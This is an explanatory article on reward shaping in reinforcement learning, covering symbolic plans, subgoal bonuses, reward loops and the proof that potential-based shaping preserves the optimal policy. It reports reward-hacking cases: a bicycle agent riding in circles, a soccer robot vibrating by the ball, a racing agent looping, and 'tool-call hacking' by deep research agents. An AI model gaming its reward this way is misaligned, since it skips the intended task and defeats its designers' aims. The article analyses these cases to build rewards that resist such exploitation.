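# Reward shaping from symbolic plans and whether it preserves the optimal policy

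## What can a symbolic plan give a learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In reward shaping, the designer adds extra rewards to the task's own so that the agent gets some feedback long before it finishes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the new reward as r′ = r + F, where r is the task's reward and F is the shaping reward.

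One source of F is a symbolic planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. It uses a simplified description of the world, made of facts such as "the robot is in room B". *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (Gehring, Asai and colleagues, 2022) compares reinforcement learning with planning. A learner may need ten billion interactions to master the video game Montezuma's Revenge, while planning researchers have long worked on problems whose solutions take well over 1,000 steps. However, the planner has the advantage of being given a description of what each action does.

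### Learning from a reward at the goal

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent starts without the probabilities or the rewards and has to find a good policy by acting.

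In a simple example, an agent starts in room A of four rooms, A, B, C and G. It can move back and forth between A and B and between B and C, and it can move from C to G, where the episode (one attempt at the task) ends. Entering G gives a reward of 10, and every other move gives 0. This is a sparse reward, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere and positive only at the goal.

The agent's aim is to collect the largest return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

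r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the route A→B→C→G has a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. An agent that goes back from B to A once before continuing to G makes two more moves and gets 6.56. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, and here it takes the agent straight to G.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards. Under the optimal policy, C has a value of 10, B has a value of 9 and A has a value of 8.1. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. Moving from C back to B has a Q-value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, while moving from C to G has a Q-value of 10. An agent with correct Q-values doesn't need a map, because it can pick the action with the highest Q-value in every room.

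Learning those numbers is the hard part. SARSA, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent takes there, and α is the step size, which sets how far a single experience shifts the estimate. Suppose α = 0.1, all estimates start at zero, and the agent happens to walk straight to G in each of its first three episodes. The first episode changes only the Q-value of moving from C to G, which rises from 0 to 1. In the second, the Q-value of moving from B to C rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09. The Q-value of moving from A, the starting room, to B first changes in the third episode, when it rises to 0.0081, a thousandth of its correct value.

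Assuming three straight walks is also generous, because all the estimates are equal before the first reward and the agent moves at random. A random walk from A takes nine moves on average to reach G. In a corridor with the goal 20 moves away, the average is 400. If one move in every room led onwards and the other returned the agent to the start, the average for a goal 20 moves away would be over two million.

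Grzes and Kudenko (2008), in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, list the same two difficulties in learning: finding out which part of a long behaviour deserves the reward, and waiting for the reward to spread backwards through the states. Their test problem is a maze of 13 by 18 cells with five rooms, two halls, and six flags placed in the rooms. The agent can step in eight directions and gets a reward only at the goal cell, in proportion to the number of flags it has brought. Reaching the goal ends the episode, however few flags the agent carries. This makes the maze harder than a long corridor, because an agent that reaches the goal by chance with one flag is rewarded, so it may repeat that behaviour and never learn to collect the other five.

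### What the planner works with

The planner in that maze uses STRIPS, which began as a problem-solving program for robots at the Stanford Research Institute. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) describe each action (they wrote "operator") by its name, preconditions and effects. The effects are two lists, one of facts that the action makes true and one of facts that it makes false. Every fact on neither list stays as it was. This convention saves a lot of work, because in an earlier system based purely on logical proof, the designer had to state that boxes stay where they are when the robot moves, and the program might have to prove it again after each move.

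In the set notation of Gehring and colleagues, a symbolic state s is the set of facts that hold. An action a is available when PRE(a) ⊆ s, meaning that all its preconditions are among those facts, and it leads to the state

(s ∖ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a)

which is s without the deleted facts and with the added ones. A plan is a sequence of actions, each available when its turn comes, that ends in a state containing all the goal facts. Grzes and Kudenko needed just two kinds of action for the flag maze:

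| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOVE(from, to) | robot_in(from), next_to(from, to) | robot_in(from) | robot_in(to) |
| TAKE(flag, area) | flag_in(flag, area), robot_in(area) | flag_in(flag, area) | taken(flag) |

For example, when the robot is in room C, TAKE(flagC, roomC) removes the fact that the flag is there and adds taken(flagC), while robot_in(roomC) stays true. The goal is to be in room D with all six flags taken. The planner's solution has 16 actions (ten moves and six takes) and begins with MOVE(hallA, hallB), MOVE(hallB, roomC) and TAKE(flagC, roomC).

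The plan does not specify the agent's individual steps. Nilsson and Fikes already separated the operator, which the planner manipulates, from the routine that drives the robot's motors. In the flag maze, nobody supplies these routines. The planner handles MOVE(hallB, roomC) as one symbol, but the agent has to discover the sequence of steps that takes it through the door.

To connect the two levels the designer writes an abstraction map, a function that assigns each detailed state of the environment to a symbolic one. In the maze it looks up which area the agent's cell belongs to and which flags the agent holds. Every cell of room B, for an agent carrying flags E and F, goes to the same symbolic state:

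robot_in(roomB) ∧ taken(flagE) ∧ taken(flagF)

Seven areas and 64 possible collections of flags make 448 symbolic states, while the table of cells and flags can have nearly 15,000 entries. The map also discards distance. A MOVE across a long hall and a MOVE through the nearest door each count as one action, so the plan with the fewest actions may not be the shortest walk.

This map lets the plan influence the agent without controlling it. The agent still chooses its own actions and updates its own Q-values, and the only change to the update rule is that r becomes r + F. In Grzes and Kudenko's design, the learning algorithm and the planner exchange only the current state and the shaping reward.

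### A plan that misses a shortcut

In the four-room example, each room is a single state, so the abstraction map maps room B to robot_in(B). The planner's domain model is its description of the objects, facts and actions. Given the moves listed above, the planner returns MOVE(A, B), MOVE(B, C), MOVE(C, G), which is also the optimal route.

Now add a hallway H that leads from A to G and that the domain model leaves out. The planner returns the same plan as before. The plan still works, in that an agent following it arrives at G and earns its 8.1. But A→H→G takes two moves and returns 9, so the plan is no longer the best thing to do. The correct Q-values show how little has changed:

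| Move | Without H | With H |
|---|---|---|
| A→B | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| A→H | – | 9 |
| B→A | 7.29 | 8.1 |
| B→C | 9 | 9 |
| C→B | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| C→G | 10 | 10 |
| H→G | – | 10 |

The optimal policy differs from the plan only in room A. From B or C, the agent should still follow the plan.

Whether an agent that takes the hallway has done well depends on what the plan is for. Usually the plan is advice. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (2021) deals with a typical case from robotics, where engineers use a planning algorithm to turn their rough knowledge of a task into an approximate plan, then use a shaping reward to convey that plan to the learner. Success is still measured by the task's own reward, so it is good if the agent finds something better than the plan.

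Symbols can also define the task. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (2022), the designer writes an automaton, a diagram of stages with conditions for passing from one to the next, and the agent succeeds only if its path satisfies the automaton. In one example, the agent must visit three regions in a fixed order. If the four-room task had been defined this way ("pass through B, then C, then enter G"), an agent that took the hallway would fail, and a return of 9 would not be available. The paper also adds a shaping reward based on the shortest remaining path through the automaton, so the same diagram both defines the task and guides the learner. When a plan is meant only as advice, however, the designer has to check whether the agent is in effect being trained to follow the plan instead of doing the original task.

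### Optimum, speed and outcome

A claim that shaping "works" can be about whether the shaping reward changes the optimal policy, how fast the agent learns with it, or what policy the agent has when training stops.

The optimal policy depends only on the MDP, not on the learning algorithm, so one can check whether a shaping reward F changes it by comparing the best policies under the original reward r and under r + F. An arbitrary F can change the optimal policy, but a theorem guarantees that F preserves it when F is a difference between numbers assigned to successive states.

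Learning speed also depends on the learner, and it can change enormously without changing the optimal policy. Earlier work had concluded that an agent with no prior information needs at least exponential time to find a goal, even when actions are deterministic. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* contains a proof that the same algorithms become tractable with one small change, either penalizing the agent for each action or changing its initial value estimates. Those estimates are not part of the MDP, so changing them cannot affect which policy is optimal. Gehring and colleagues choose a reward of −1 per step for a related reason. Estimates that start at zero are then too optimistic, so each action the agent tries soon looks worse than those it has not tried, and it explores more widely.

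A training run of limited length may end before the agent learns the optimal policy, even if a theorem guarantees that the algorithm eventually converges to it. In the hallway example, suppose that early training without any shaping reward has left the agent with a correct estimate of 8.1 for moving from A to B and an estimate of zero for the untried move to H. The agent takes the move with the higher estimate, except that one time in ten it picks at random, so it enters H on one visit to A in twenty. With α = 0.1, the estimate for H needs 38 trips to rise above 8.1, which takes 760 visits to A on average. If the designer stops training after 500 episodes, the agent will very probably still prefer the planned route, even though the optimal policy goes through the hallway.

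Grzes and Kudenko ran into this gap in practice when they gave the planner faulty knowledge. They used the form of shaping that preserves the optimal policy, but their learners were "not always able to converge to the optimum". They add that people often want an acceptable policy in reasonable time. Whether a suboptimal policy is acceptable depends on how much return it loses. In the hallway example the agent loses a tenth of its return, but in the flag maze, SARSA without any shaping learned to collect only one flag out of six.

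## What goes wrong when every plan step earns a bonus?

The simplest way to turn a plan into a shaping reward is to give the agent a fixed reward, called a subgoal bonus, each time it reaches a plan step, with no matching penalty for leaving that step. In the four-room example, the plan passes through room B, so the designer might add a bonus b each time the agent enters room B.

The bonus speeds up early learning. With b = 1, the agent's first move from A to B raises the Q-value of that move from 0 to 0.1. Without the bonus, three straight walks to the goal raised it only to 0.0081. But the bonus also changes what the agent maximizes, and if it is large enough, the best policy under r + F is no longer the best policy under r.

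### Circling for the bonus

An agent that starts in A can enter B, go back to A and enter B again. It collects b on its first move, its third, its fifth and so on, which gives a return of

b + γ²b + γ⁴b + … = b/(1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9 this is b/0.19, or about 5.26b. The planned route collects the bonus once and then the reward at the goal, for a return of b + 10γ², or b + 8.1. Circling is therefore better when

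b/(1 − γ²) > b + 10γ²

Subtracting b from both sides and dividing by γ² gives b/(1 − γ²) > 10, so the threshold is b = 10(1 − γ²) = 1.9. With a bonus of 2, circling forever has a return of 10.53, compared with 10.1 for going to the goal, even though the circling agent receives no task reward. A cycle that gives positive shaping reward each time round, such as A→B→A, is called a reward loop.

For a goal reward of 10, the threshold drops quickly from 1.9 as γ rises or the goal gets farther away. At γ = 0.99 it is 0.199, and with no discounting any positive bonus is too large, because the agent can collect it without limit. If the goal were 20 moves beyond B instead of two, the threshold at γ = 0.9 would be 0.285. This is awkward for the designer, since a distant goal is the main reason for adding a bonus.

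Adding bonuses to more steps of the plan also makes the problem worse. If C carries the same bonus as B, the agent can go back and forth between the two and collect b on every move. The return from this loop is b/(1 − γ) = 10b, so the threshold falls from 1.9 to 1.

A plan step allows a loop only if the agent can undo and redo it to earn the bonus again. In STRIPS, the delete lists show when this is possible. In the flag maze, MOVE(hallA, hallB) makes robot_in(hallB) true and the next MOVE makes it false again, so the agent can earn a bonus for entering a hall an unlimited number of times. But no action deletes taken(flagC), so the agent can earn a bonus for taking flags at most six times in an episode.

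### Taking the longer route

The obvious fix is to give each bonus only once per episode. The agent's state then has to record whether it has already collected the bonus. Otherwise the same move from the same state could earn b the first time and nothing later, and the reward would no longer be Markov. An agent that circles between A and B now earns b only once, and in the original four rooms the optimal policy again goes straight to G.

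But the hallway H adds a shorter route, A→H→G, which has a return of 9 and collects no bonus. The planned route through B has a return of b + 8.1, so a bonus b above 0.9 makes it optimal, even though it takes three moves instead of two. The table gives the returns from room A for three sizes of bonus.

| Behaviour | Task reward only | b = 0.5 | b = 1.5 | b = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, A→H→G | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
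| Planned route, A→B→C→G | 8.1 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Circling, bonus on every entry | 0 | 2.63 | 7.89 | 13.16 |
| Circling, bonus on first entry only | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

This second failure is a detour, in which the agent reaches the goal by a worse route that collects more bonuses. It involves no cycle, so removing the reward loops does not prevent it. Here too, more bonuses lower the threshold. If B and C each give a bonus of b once, the planned route has a return of 1.9b + 8.1, which overtakes the hallway's return at b = 0.47.

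A detour usually does less damage than a loop. The agent takes a worse route only when the extra bonuses make up for the loss, so the loss can't exceed the bonuses available. In the table, the agent loses 0.9 whether b is 1.5 or 2.5. Some methods are designed to allow such a loss in exchange for faster learning. When bonuses can be repeated, this limit on the loss is nearly useless, because the available bonuses add up to more than the goal is worth.

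Detours can also arise when the shaping reward measures something continuous. *NFQ2.0* (2025) looks at CartPole, a standard control problem in which a moving cart has to bring a pole upright and keep it there, using a shaping function that favours height. The paper suggests that a policy that gets the pole to a certain height sooner might score better on average than one that takes a little longer to reach that height but gets to the upright success zone sooner. It recommends a plain time penalty if speed is what matters. It also tries replacing the shaping with one recorded episode of a good policy, which shows the learner where the goal is without adding anything to the reward.

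### The bicycle and the soccer robot

The best-known reward loop comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to learn to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. It used Sarsa(λ), a version of SARSA that corrects the estimates for several recent moves at once instead of only the last one.

In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving ..." (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point. They recognized that their reward function had rewarded this behaviour.

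In a simplified version of the reward, the agent gets one point for each metre it moves closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it moves 40 metres closer and then 40 metres away, so each lap earns 40 points. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Without discounting, the circling agent matches that total after 25 laps and earns more with each further lap.

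The bicycle agent was rewarded for heading towards the goal, and this reward was not based on a symbolic plan. The case is therefore evidence about rewarding progress without penalizing its reversal, and bonuses for plan steps are only one way of doing that.

Later accounts of the bicycle differ from the passage that Klassen quotes. *ELLA* (2021), a paper on rewarding agents for completing subtasks, says the agent circles the goal, while *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) says it rides in small circles near the goal. In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) says the extra reward is for balancing. These would be different faults. For example, an agent with a bonus for balancing could collect it while riding in any direction, and a penalty for riding away from the goal would not stop the bonus from building up.

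The soccer robot is closer to a subgoal bonus, because any plan for scoring would include getting to the ball. The robot's designers rewarded it for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* credits this story to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* describes the robot as alternating between touching the ball and not touching it, but presents this as something an agent might learn. Parr explains that the repeated rewards for touching the ball add up to more than the reward for scoring.

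The loop formula also applies here. Breaking contact and touching the ball again can take as few as two moves, the same as going from B to A and back. If γ = 0.9 and scoring is worth 10 and takes 20 moves from the first touch, a bonus above 0.285 per touch makes vibrating the better choice.

Ng and colleagues trace several such "bugs" to shaping rewards that are not differences of potentials. Their account covers a wider range of rewards than bonuses for plan steps, but the fault is the same.

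A later agent, trained by OpenAI on a racing game, also went round in circles instead of finishing the race. OpenAI suggested that a small amount of feedback on its behaviour might have prevented this. Another suggestion was for the agent to learn from many racing games that finishing is usually the goal. But a reward inferred from other games could be wrong for a new one.

Clear cases from 2025 or 2026 of an agent exploiting bonuses for plan steps are hard to find. The closest is in *Proof-of-Use* (2025), which describes "tool-call hacking" by deep research agents, AI systems that use tools to gather evidence for an answer. A tool call is a step towards the answer, much as entering B is a step towards G, so rewarding calls would carry the same risk. But tool-call hacking doesn't show that a bonus per step caused it. The argument against bonuses for a planner's steps rests mainly on the arithmetic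 and on these older cases, none of which involved a planner.

The survey *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to obtain reward, into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed and the agent behaves validly under it, and in the second, the agent exploits a bug or a gap in the environment. An agent circling between A and B belongs to the first kind, since every move is legal and the designer offered every bonus. For that kind, the survey generally advises changing what the agent is rewarded for.

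### Repairing the bonus

One option is to make the bonus smaller. In the hallway example, any bonus below 0.9 preserves the optimal policy, but calculating that limit required the returns of both routes, including one the planner didn't know about. If the planned route took 20 moves and an unknown shortcut took 19, the safe limit for a single bonus would be 0.15. A designer who could calculate these limits in advance would already know most of what the agent is supposed to learn. Parr calls balancing the scale of the rewards "tricky in practice".

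*ELLA* proposes a more precise rule, that the bonus should be small enough for every failed attempt to earn less than an optimal one. If that makes the bonus too small for the agent to learn from, the designer can multiply the bonus and the goal reward by the same number. In the hallway example, a bonus of 1.5 satisfies the rule, because circling has a return of 7.89 and the hallway has a return of 9. But the planned detour has a return of 9.6, more than the hallway, and the rule allows this because the detour reaches the goal. *ELLA* therefore treats policy invariance, the requirement that shaping leave the set of optimal policies unchanged, as a separate condition.

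Even a bonus below the threshold can slow learning. Suppose b = 1, the hallway is closed, and early training has led the agent to value going back from C to B at 5.26, which is what circling is worth, and the untried move into G at zero. With the same step size and share of random moves as in the earlier hallway calculation, the agent must enter G eight times before its estimate for that move exceeds 5.26, which takes 160 visits to C on average. With no bonus and all estimates at zero, the agent would prefer G after entering it once.

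A penalty for every move makes looping less attractive, because an agent that loops incurs it forever. In the running example, a penalty of c per move raises the threshold for looping from 1.9 to 1.9 + 1.71c. If the agent can collect the bonus only once, the penalty raises the threshold for the detour from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.81c. Both thresholds still exist, so the designer still has to know their values.

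Klassen gives an example in which the penalty for each move is too small to stop the agent from looping. There is no discounting, every move before the goal has a penalty of 1, and each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. Moving forwards and then back earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so by repeating this enough times the agent can collect more than the reward of 100 at the goal. A penalty above 1.5 would stop this loop.

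But raising the penalty per move can make it optimal to end the episode without reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is 20 moves away and a pit in the next cell ends the episode with no reward. Under the task's own reward, walking to the goal has a return of 1.35 and falling into the pit has a return of 0. With a penalty of 1 per move, the returns are −7.43 for the walk and −1 for the pit, so the optimal policy is to walk into the pit.

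The remaining fix is to penalize going back. In Klassen's example, the designer subtracts 3 for each backward move, in addition to the 1 subtracted for every move. A round trip then earns 3 − 3 − 1 − 1 = −2. A penalty equal to the bonus cancels it, so circling brings no extra reward however large the bonus is.

With discounting, the penalty for leaving B has to be larger than the bonus, because it comes one move later and so counts for less. To cancel a bonus of 2.5 at γ = 0.9, the penalty has to be 2.5/0.9, or about 2.78. The designer also has to decide which moves out of B to penalize. If only the move from B back to A is penalized, the agent can go from B to C and back instead, and collect the bonus on each return. The table compares the repairs in the hallway example, all starting from a bonus of 2.5 on every entry to B.

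| Repair | Best loop | Planned route | Hallway | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.16 | 10.6 | 9 | Loop |
| Halve the bonus to 1.25 | 6.58 | 9.35 | 9 | Planned route |
| Pay the bonus once | 2.5 | 10.6 | 9 | Planned route |
| Charge 1 for every move | 3.16 | 7.89 | 7.1 | Planned route |
| Charge 2.78 for moving from B to A | 13.16 | 10.6 | 9 | Loop |
| Charge 2.78 for every departure from B | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | Hallway |

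Only the last repair makes the hallway the best route again. It penalises the agent even for moving from B to C, the right direction under the plan. If the agent kept the bonus on its way to the goal, the planned route would have an advantage over the hallway, and that advantage causes the detour. When every departure carries the penalty, all three behaviours have the same returns as under the task's own reward.

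The charge also has to be the right size. If it were larger than 2.78, each visit to B would be a net loss for the agent, which might then avoid B even when the best route runs through it. Parr states that, without discounting, the shaping rewards around any cycle should add up to zero.

A designer can meet this requirement by giving each room a number Φ, its potential. Let Φ(B) = 2.78 and Φ = 0 for every other room. Entering B then earns a bonus of γΦ(B) = 2.5, and leaving B incurs a penalty of Φ(B) = 2.78. This method is called potential-based shaping, and its formula is F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

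## Why does a difference of potentials leave the optimal policy unchanged?

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, whatever number Φ(s) the designer gives to each state s. If F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every transition, with the task's own discount factor γ, then a policy is optimal under r + F exactly when it is optimal under r. Without discounting (γ = 1), Klassen lists two more assumptions. There must be a final state that the agent can't leave and that yields no further reward, and every policy must eventually reach it. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023), Porteus published a similar result in 1975 as the "transformation method".

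Both standard proofs are easy to check in the four rooms. Let the potential rise by 2 with each step of the plan, so Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 2 and Φ(C) = 4. The goal G has a potential of 0 because the episode ends there, and the hallway H does too because it is not in the domain model.

### Adding up the shaping rewards

On the planned route, the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 for entering B, 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 for entering C and 0 − 4 = −4 for entering G. With discounting, these add up to

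1.8 + 0.9 × 1.6 − 0.81 × 4 = 0

so the route still has a return of 8.1. The agent gets its encouragement early and pays it back at the goal.

The same cancellation happens on any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … The discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. Then γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After T moves only the two ends are left:

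γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) completes the argument for tasks that never end. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same constant and can't change which policy is best. The shift is the same on every path from s₀, so it is also the same on average when chance affects the moves.

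Room A has a potential of 0, so shaping doesn't change returns from A. The loop A→B→A earns 1.8 and then −2, which is worth −1.8 after discounting, so the total is zero. An agent that circles forever gains nothing from shaping, whereas a bonus of 2.5 on every entry to B gave it 13.16.

Not every loop earns exactly zero, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Starting from B, the loop B→C→B earns 1.6 − 0.9 × 2.2 = −0.38. If the potentials of B and C were −2 and −4 instead, each lap would earn +0.38, but looping forever would still give the agent no advantage over leaving. The discounted laps add up to 0.38/(1 − 0.81) = 2, which is also the total shaping reward for walking straight from B to G.

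The condition that Φ is bounded matters only when there are infinitely many states. For example, in an endless corridor with a discount factor of 0.9, the potential could start at 1 and grow by a factor of 1/0.9 with each cell. Walking onwards then earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × Φ/0.9 − Φ = 0 on every move, while standing still in the first cell earns −0.1 per move, or −1 in total after discounting. The totals differ because the potential grows as fast as discounting shrinks it.

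### The proof from the Bellman equation

The second proof covers every state at once, and it shows what happens to the Q-values. It starts from the Bellman equation, which holds for the correct Q-values under the optimal policy:

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. In words, a move is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move after it. Following Klassen, subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again:

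Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. So the numbers Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfy the Bellman equation of the shaped task. With γ below 1 that equation has only one solution, which means that

shaped Q*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The table checks this with the hallway open.

| Move | Shaping reward F | Q* under r | Q* under r + F |
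|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 1.8 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| A→H | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B→A | −2 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| B→C | 1.6 | 9 | 7 |
| C→B | −2.2 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| C→G | −4 | 10 | 6 |
| H→G | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The values of both moves out of B fall by 2 and those of both moves out of C fall by 4, so the better move in each room stays the better one. Parr explains that this happens because Φ doesn't depend on the action. The shaping reward does differ between actions, since moving from A to B earns 1.8 immediately and moving from A to H earns nothing, but the agent loses that advantage later on the planned route.

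The identity also holds for the Q-values of any other policy, so shaping preserves how much worse one policy is than another. In the hallway example, the planned route is worse by 0.9 with or without shaping. Klassen concludes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) notes that shaping keeps the ranking of policies by return. This is useful because training often stops at a policy that is only close to the best.

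Neither proof assumes that the potential is correct, so the guarantee holds even when it is wrong, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) also stresses. Suppose the domain model wrongly describes room C as a trap and the designer sets Φ(C) = −100. Moving from B to C then gives a reward of −90 − 2 = −92. Moving from C to G gives the task's 10 plus 100 for leaving C, so the Q-value of moving from B to C is −92 + 0.9 × 110 = 7. This is the same as in the table, so the agent should still go through C.

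A false plan therefore can't change the optimal policy, though it can make that policy hard to find. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. Parr calls the damage from a terrible potential "limited", which is true of the optimal policy but not of training time.

### Potentials for subgoals

If any potential is safe, the designer can choose one that helps the agent. The ideal potential would be each state's true value under the optimal policy. With the hallway closed, these values are Φ(A) = 8.1, Φ(B) = 9 and Φ(C) = 10. Every move along the planned route then earns a total reward of exactly 0, including the move into G, where the task reward is 10 and the shaping reward is −10. Moving from B back to A earns −1.71, and moving from C back to B earns −1.9. The agent can therefore choose the right move from the immediate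 reward alone, without looking ahead.

Since a designer doesn't know these values in advance, Ng and colleagues built rough estimates of them, one from the distance to the goal and one from subgoals. For the first, they used a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. A step goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so an agent heading for the goal gets about 0.8 cells closer per step. Their potential was

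Φ₀ = −(distance to the goal)/0.8

with the distance counted in horizontal and vertical steps. An agent ten cells away has a potential of −12.5. They also tried half of this potential.

In their second grid the agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal. The state records how many it has picked up. If n is that number and t is an estimate of the steps the task takes, the potential is

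Φ₀ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

This divides the task into five equal legs and assumes the agent is halfway through the current one. With t = 40, the potential is −36 at the start and −28, −20, −12 and −4 after the successive flags. Ng and colleagues also tested a more finely tuned estimate, and report that both kinds of potential can reduce learning time substantially. But people who knew the grids well wrote these potentials, so the experiments are evidence for the value of good estimates and don't show how an agent copes with a wrong one.

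The subgoal potential behaves much like the subgoal bonuses that caused trouble in the four rooms. Without discounting, F is zero while the agent walks between flags and 8 each time it picks one up, so it acts as a one-time bonus for each flag. This does no harm here because the agent can't put a flag back and every completed run collects all four. Including the final 4 for reaching the goal, each completed run receives the same total of 36. In the four rooms, the hallway bypasses B, so even a one-time bonus for reaching B could cause a detour.

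### Potentials as starting estimates

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found that raising an agent's initial value estimates can replace the shaping rewards and produce the same learning. He compared an agent that receives the shaping reward F in addition to the task's reward with one that receives only the task's reward. The second agent's estimate for every action in state s starts higher by Φ(s). If both agents have the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount.

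The proof is by induction on the updates. Wiewiora worked with Q-learning, a relative of SARSA that corrects an estimate using the best next Q-value instead of the Q-value of the next action taken. For the agent without shaping, the error in an estimate contains γΦ(s′), from the estimate for the next state, and −Φ(s), from the estimate being corrected. Their sum is F, which the other agent receives as a reward. So if the two agents' Q-tables have changed equally so far, the next update also changes them equally. The result extends to SARSA. The table shows the first walk along the planned route, with a step size of 0.1.

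| Move | Agent with shaping rewards | Agent with estimates starting at Φ |
|---|---|---|
| A→B | 0 → 0.18 | 0 → 0.18 |
| B→C | 0 → 0.16 | 2 → 2.16 |
| C→G | 0 → 0.6 | 4 → 4.6 |

Here the first episode changes all three estimates, whereas without shaping or raised starting estimates it changed only the one for moving from C to G.

The two agents also behave alike if they choose actions by the differences between Q-values rather than by their absolute size. Wiewiora lists the usual methods that do this, including always taking the action with the highest Q-value and taking it except for occasional random moves. For a task with a table of states, he advises setting the initial Q-values instead of using shaping rewards.

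A plan encoded as a potential gives the agent initial guesses about the value of each action, which experience has to overwrite. With a step size of 0.1, the initial guess still has a weight of 35% in the estimate after ten updates and just under 10% after 22. If the agent never tries an action, its guess for that action doesn't change.

The guesses are also less specific than a plan, because all actions in a state start with the same estimate. In room B, both moves start at 2, so the agent at first has no reason to prefer C. The potential of the next room matters only after the agent has tried a move. For example, one step back to A lowers the estimate for that move to about 1.8, and C then looks better.

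A false guess can discourage the agent in the same way. With Φ(C) = −100, a single move to C lowers the estimate for that move from 2 to −7.2. From then on, an agent that takes the move with the highest estimate turns back towards A, even though C is on the best route from B. Wiewiora advises choosing the potential carefully, because initial estimates that are too low can make the search for the goal exponentially long.

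The equivalence is less certain for agents that use a neural network instead of a table, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that it holds for them. In an example Bahrpeyma gives, Müller and Kudenko found that adding the same constant to every potential measurably improved shaping in deep reinforcement learning, although in theory it should make no relevant difference.

### When is another kind of bonus safe?

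The second half of the 1999 theorem is that if F is not a difference of potentials, adding F changes the optimal policy for some transition probabilities and task rewards. These are chosen after F is fixed, so the theorem does not show that F changes the optimal policy in every task.

A bonus b for entering B can change which route is optimal. Suppose A leads to two rooms, B and D, which both lead to a room E. The task pays b/2 for entering D and nothing for entering B. Going through D is better by b/2 under the task's own reward, but going through B is better by b/2 once the bonus is added. This happens however small b is. A difference of potentials couldn't cause the switch, because both routes take two moves from A to E and so earn the same γ²Φ(E) − Φ(A). Jenner and colleagues show more generally that if the agent might be able to move from any state to any other, every F that isn't a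 difference of bounded potentials gives different totals to some pair of two-move routes with the same start and end.

A bonus that isn't a difference of potentials can still leave the optimal policy of a particular task unchanged. In the hallway example, a bonus of 0.5 for entering B does so because it is below the threshold of 0.9. But the designer can't know that a bonus is safe in this way without knowing the task.

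The original proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the agent moves, so even jumps between distant states are possible. This is rarely realistic. In a grid, for instance, the designer usually knows that the agent moves only between neighbouring cells and is unsure only about where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues prove that, under this kind of partial knowledge, differences of potentials are still the only additive rewards guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their proof requires, roughly, that wherever two next states are possible, the agent might be able to choose between them.

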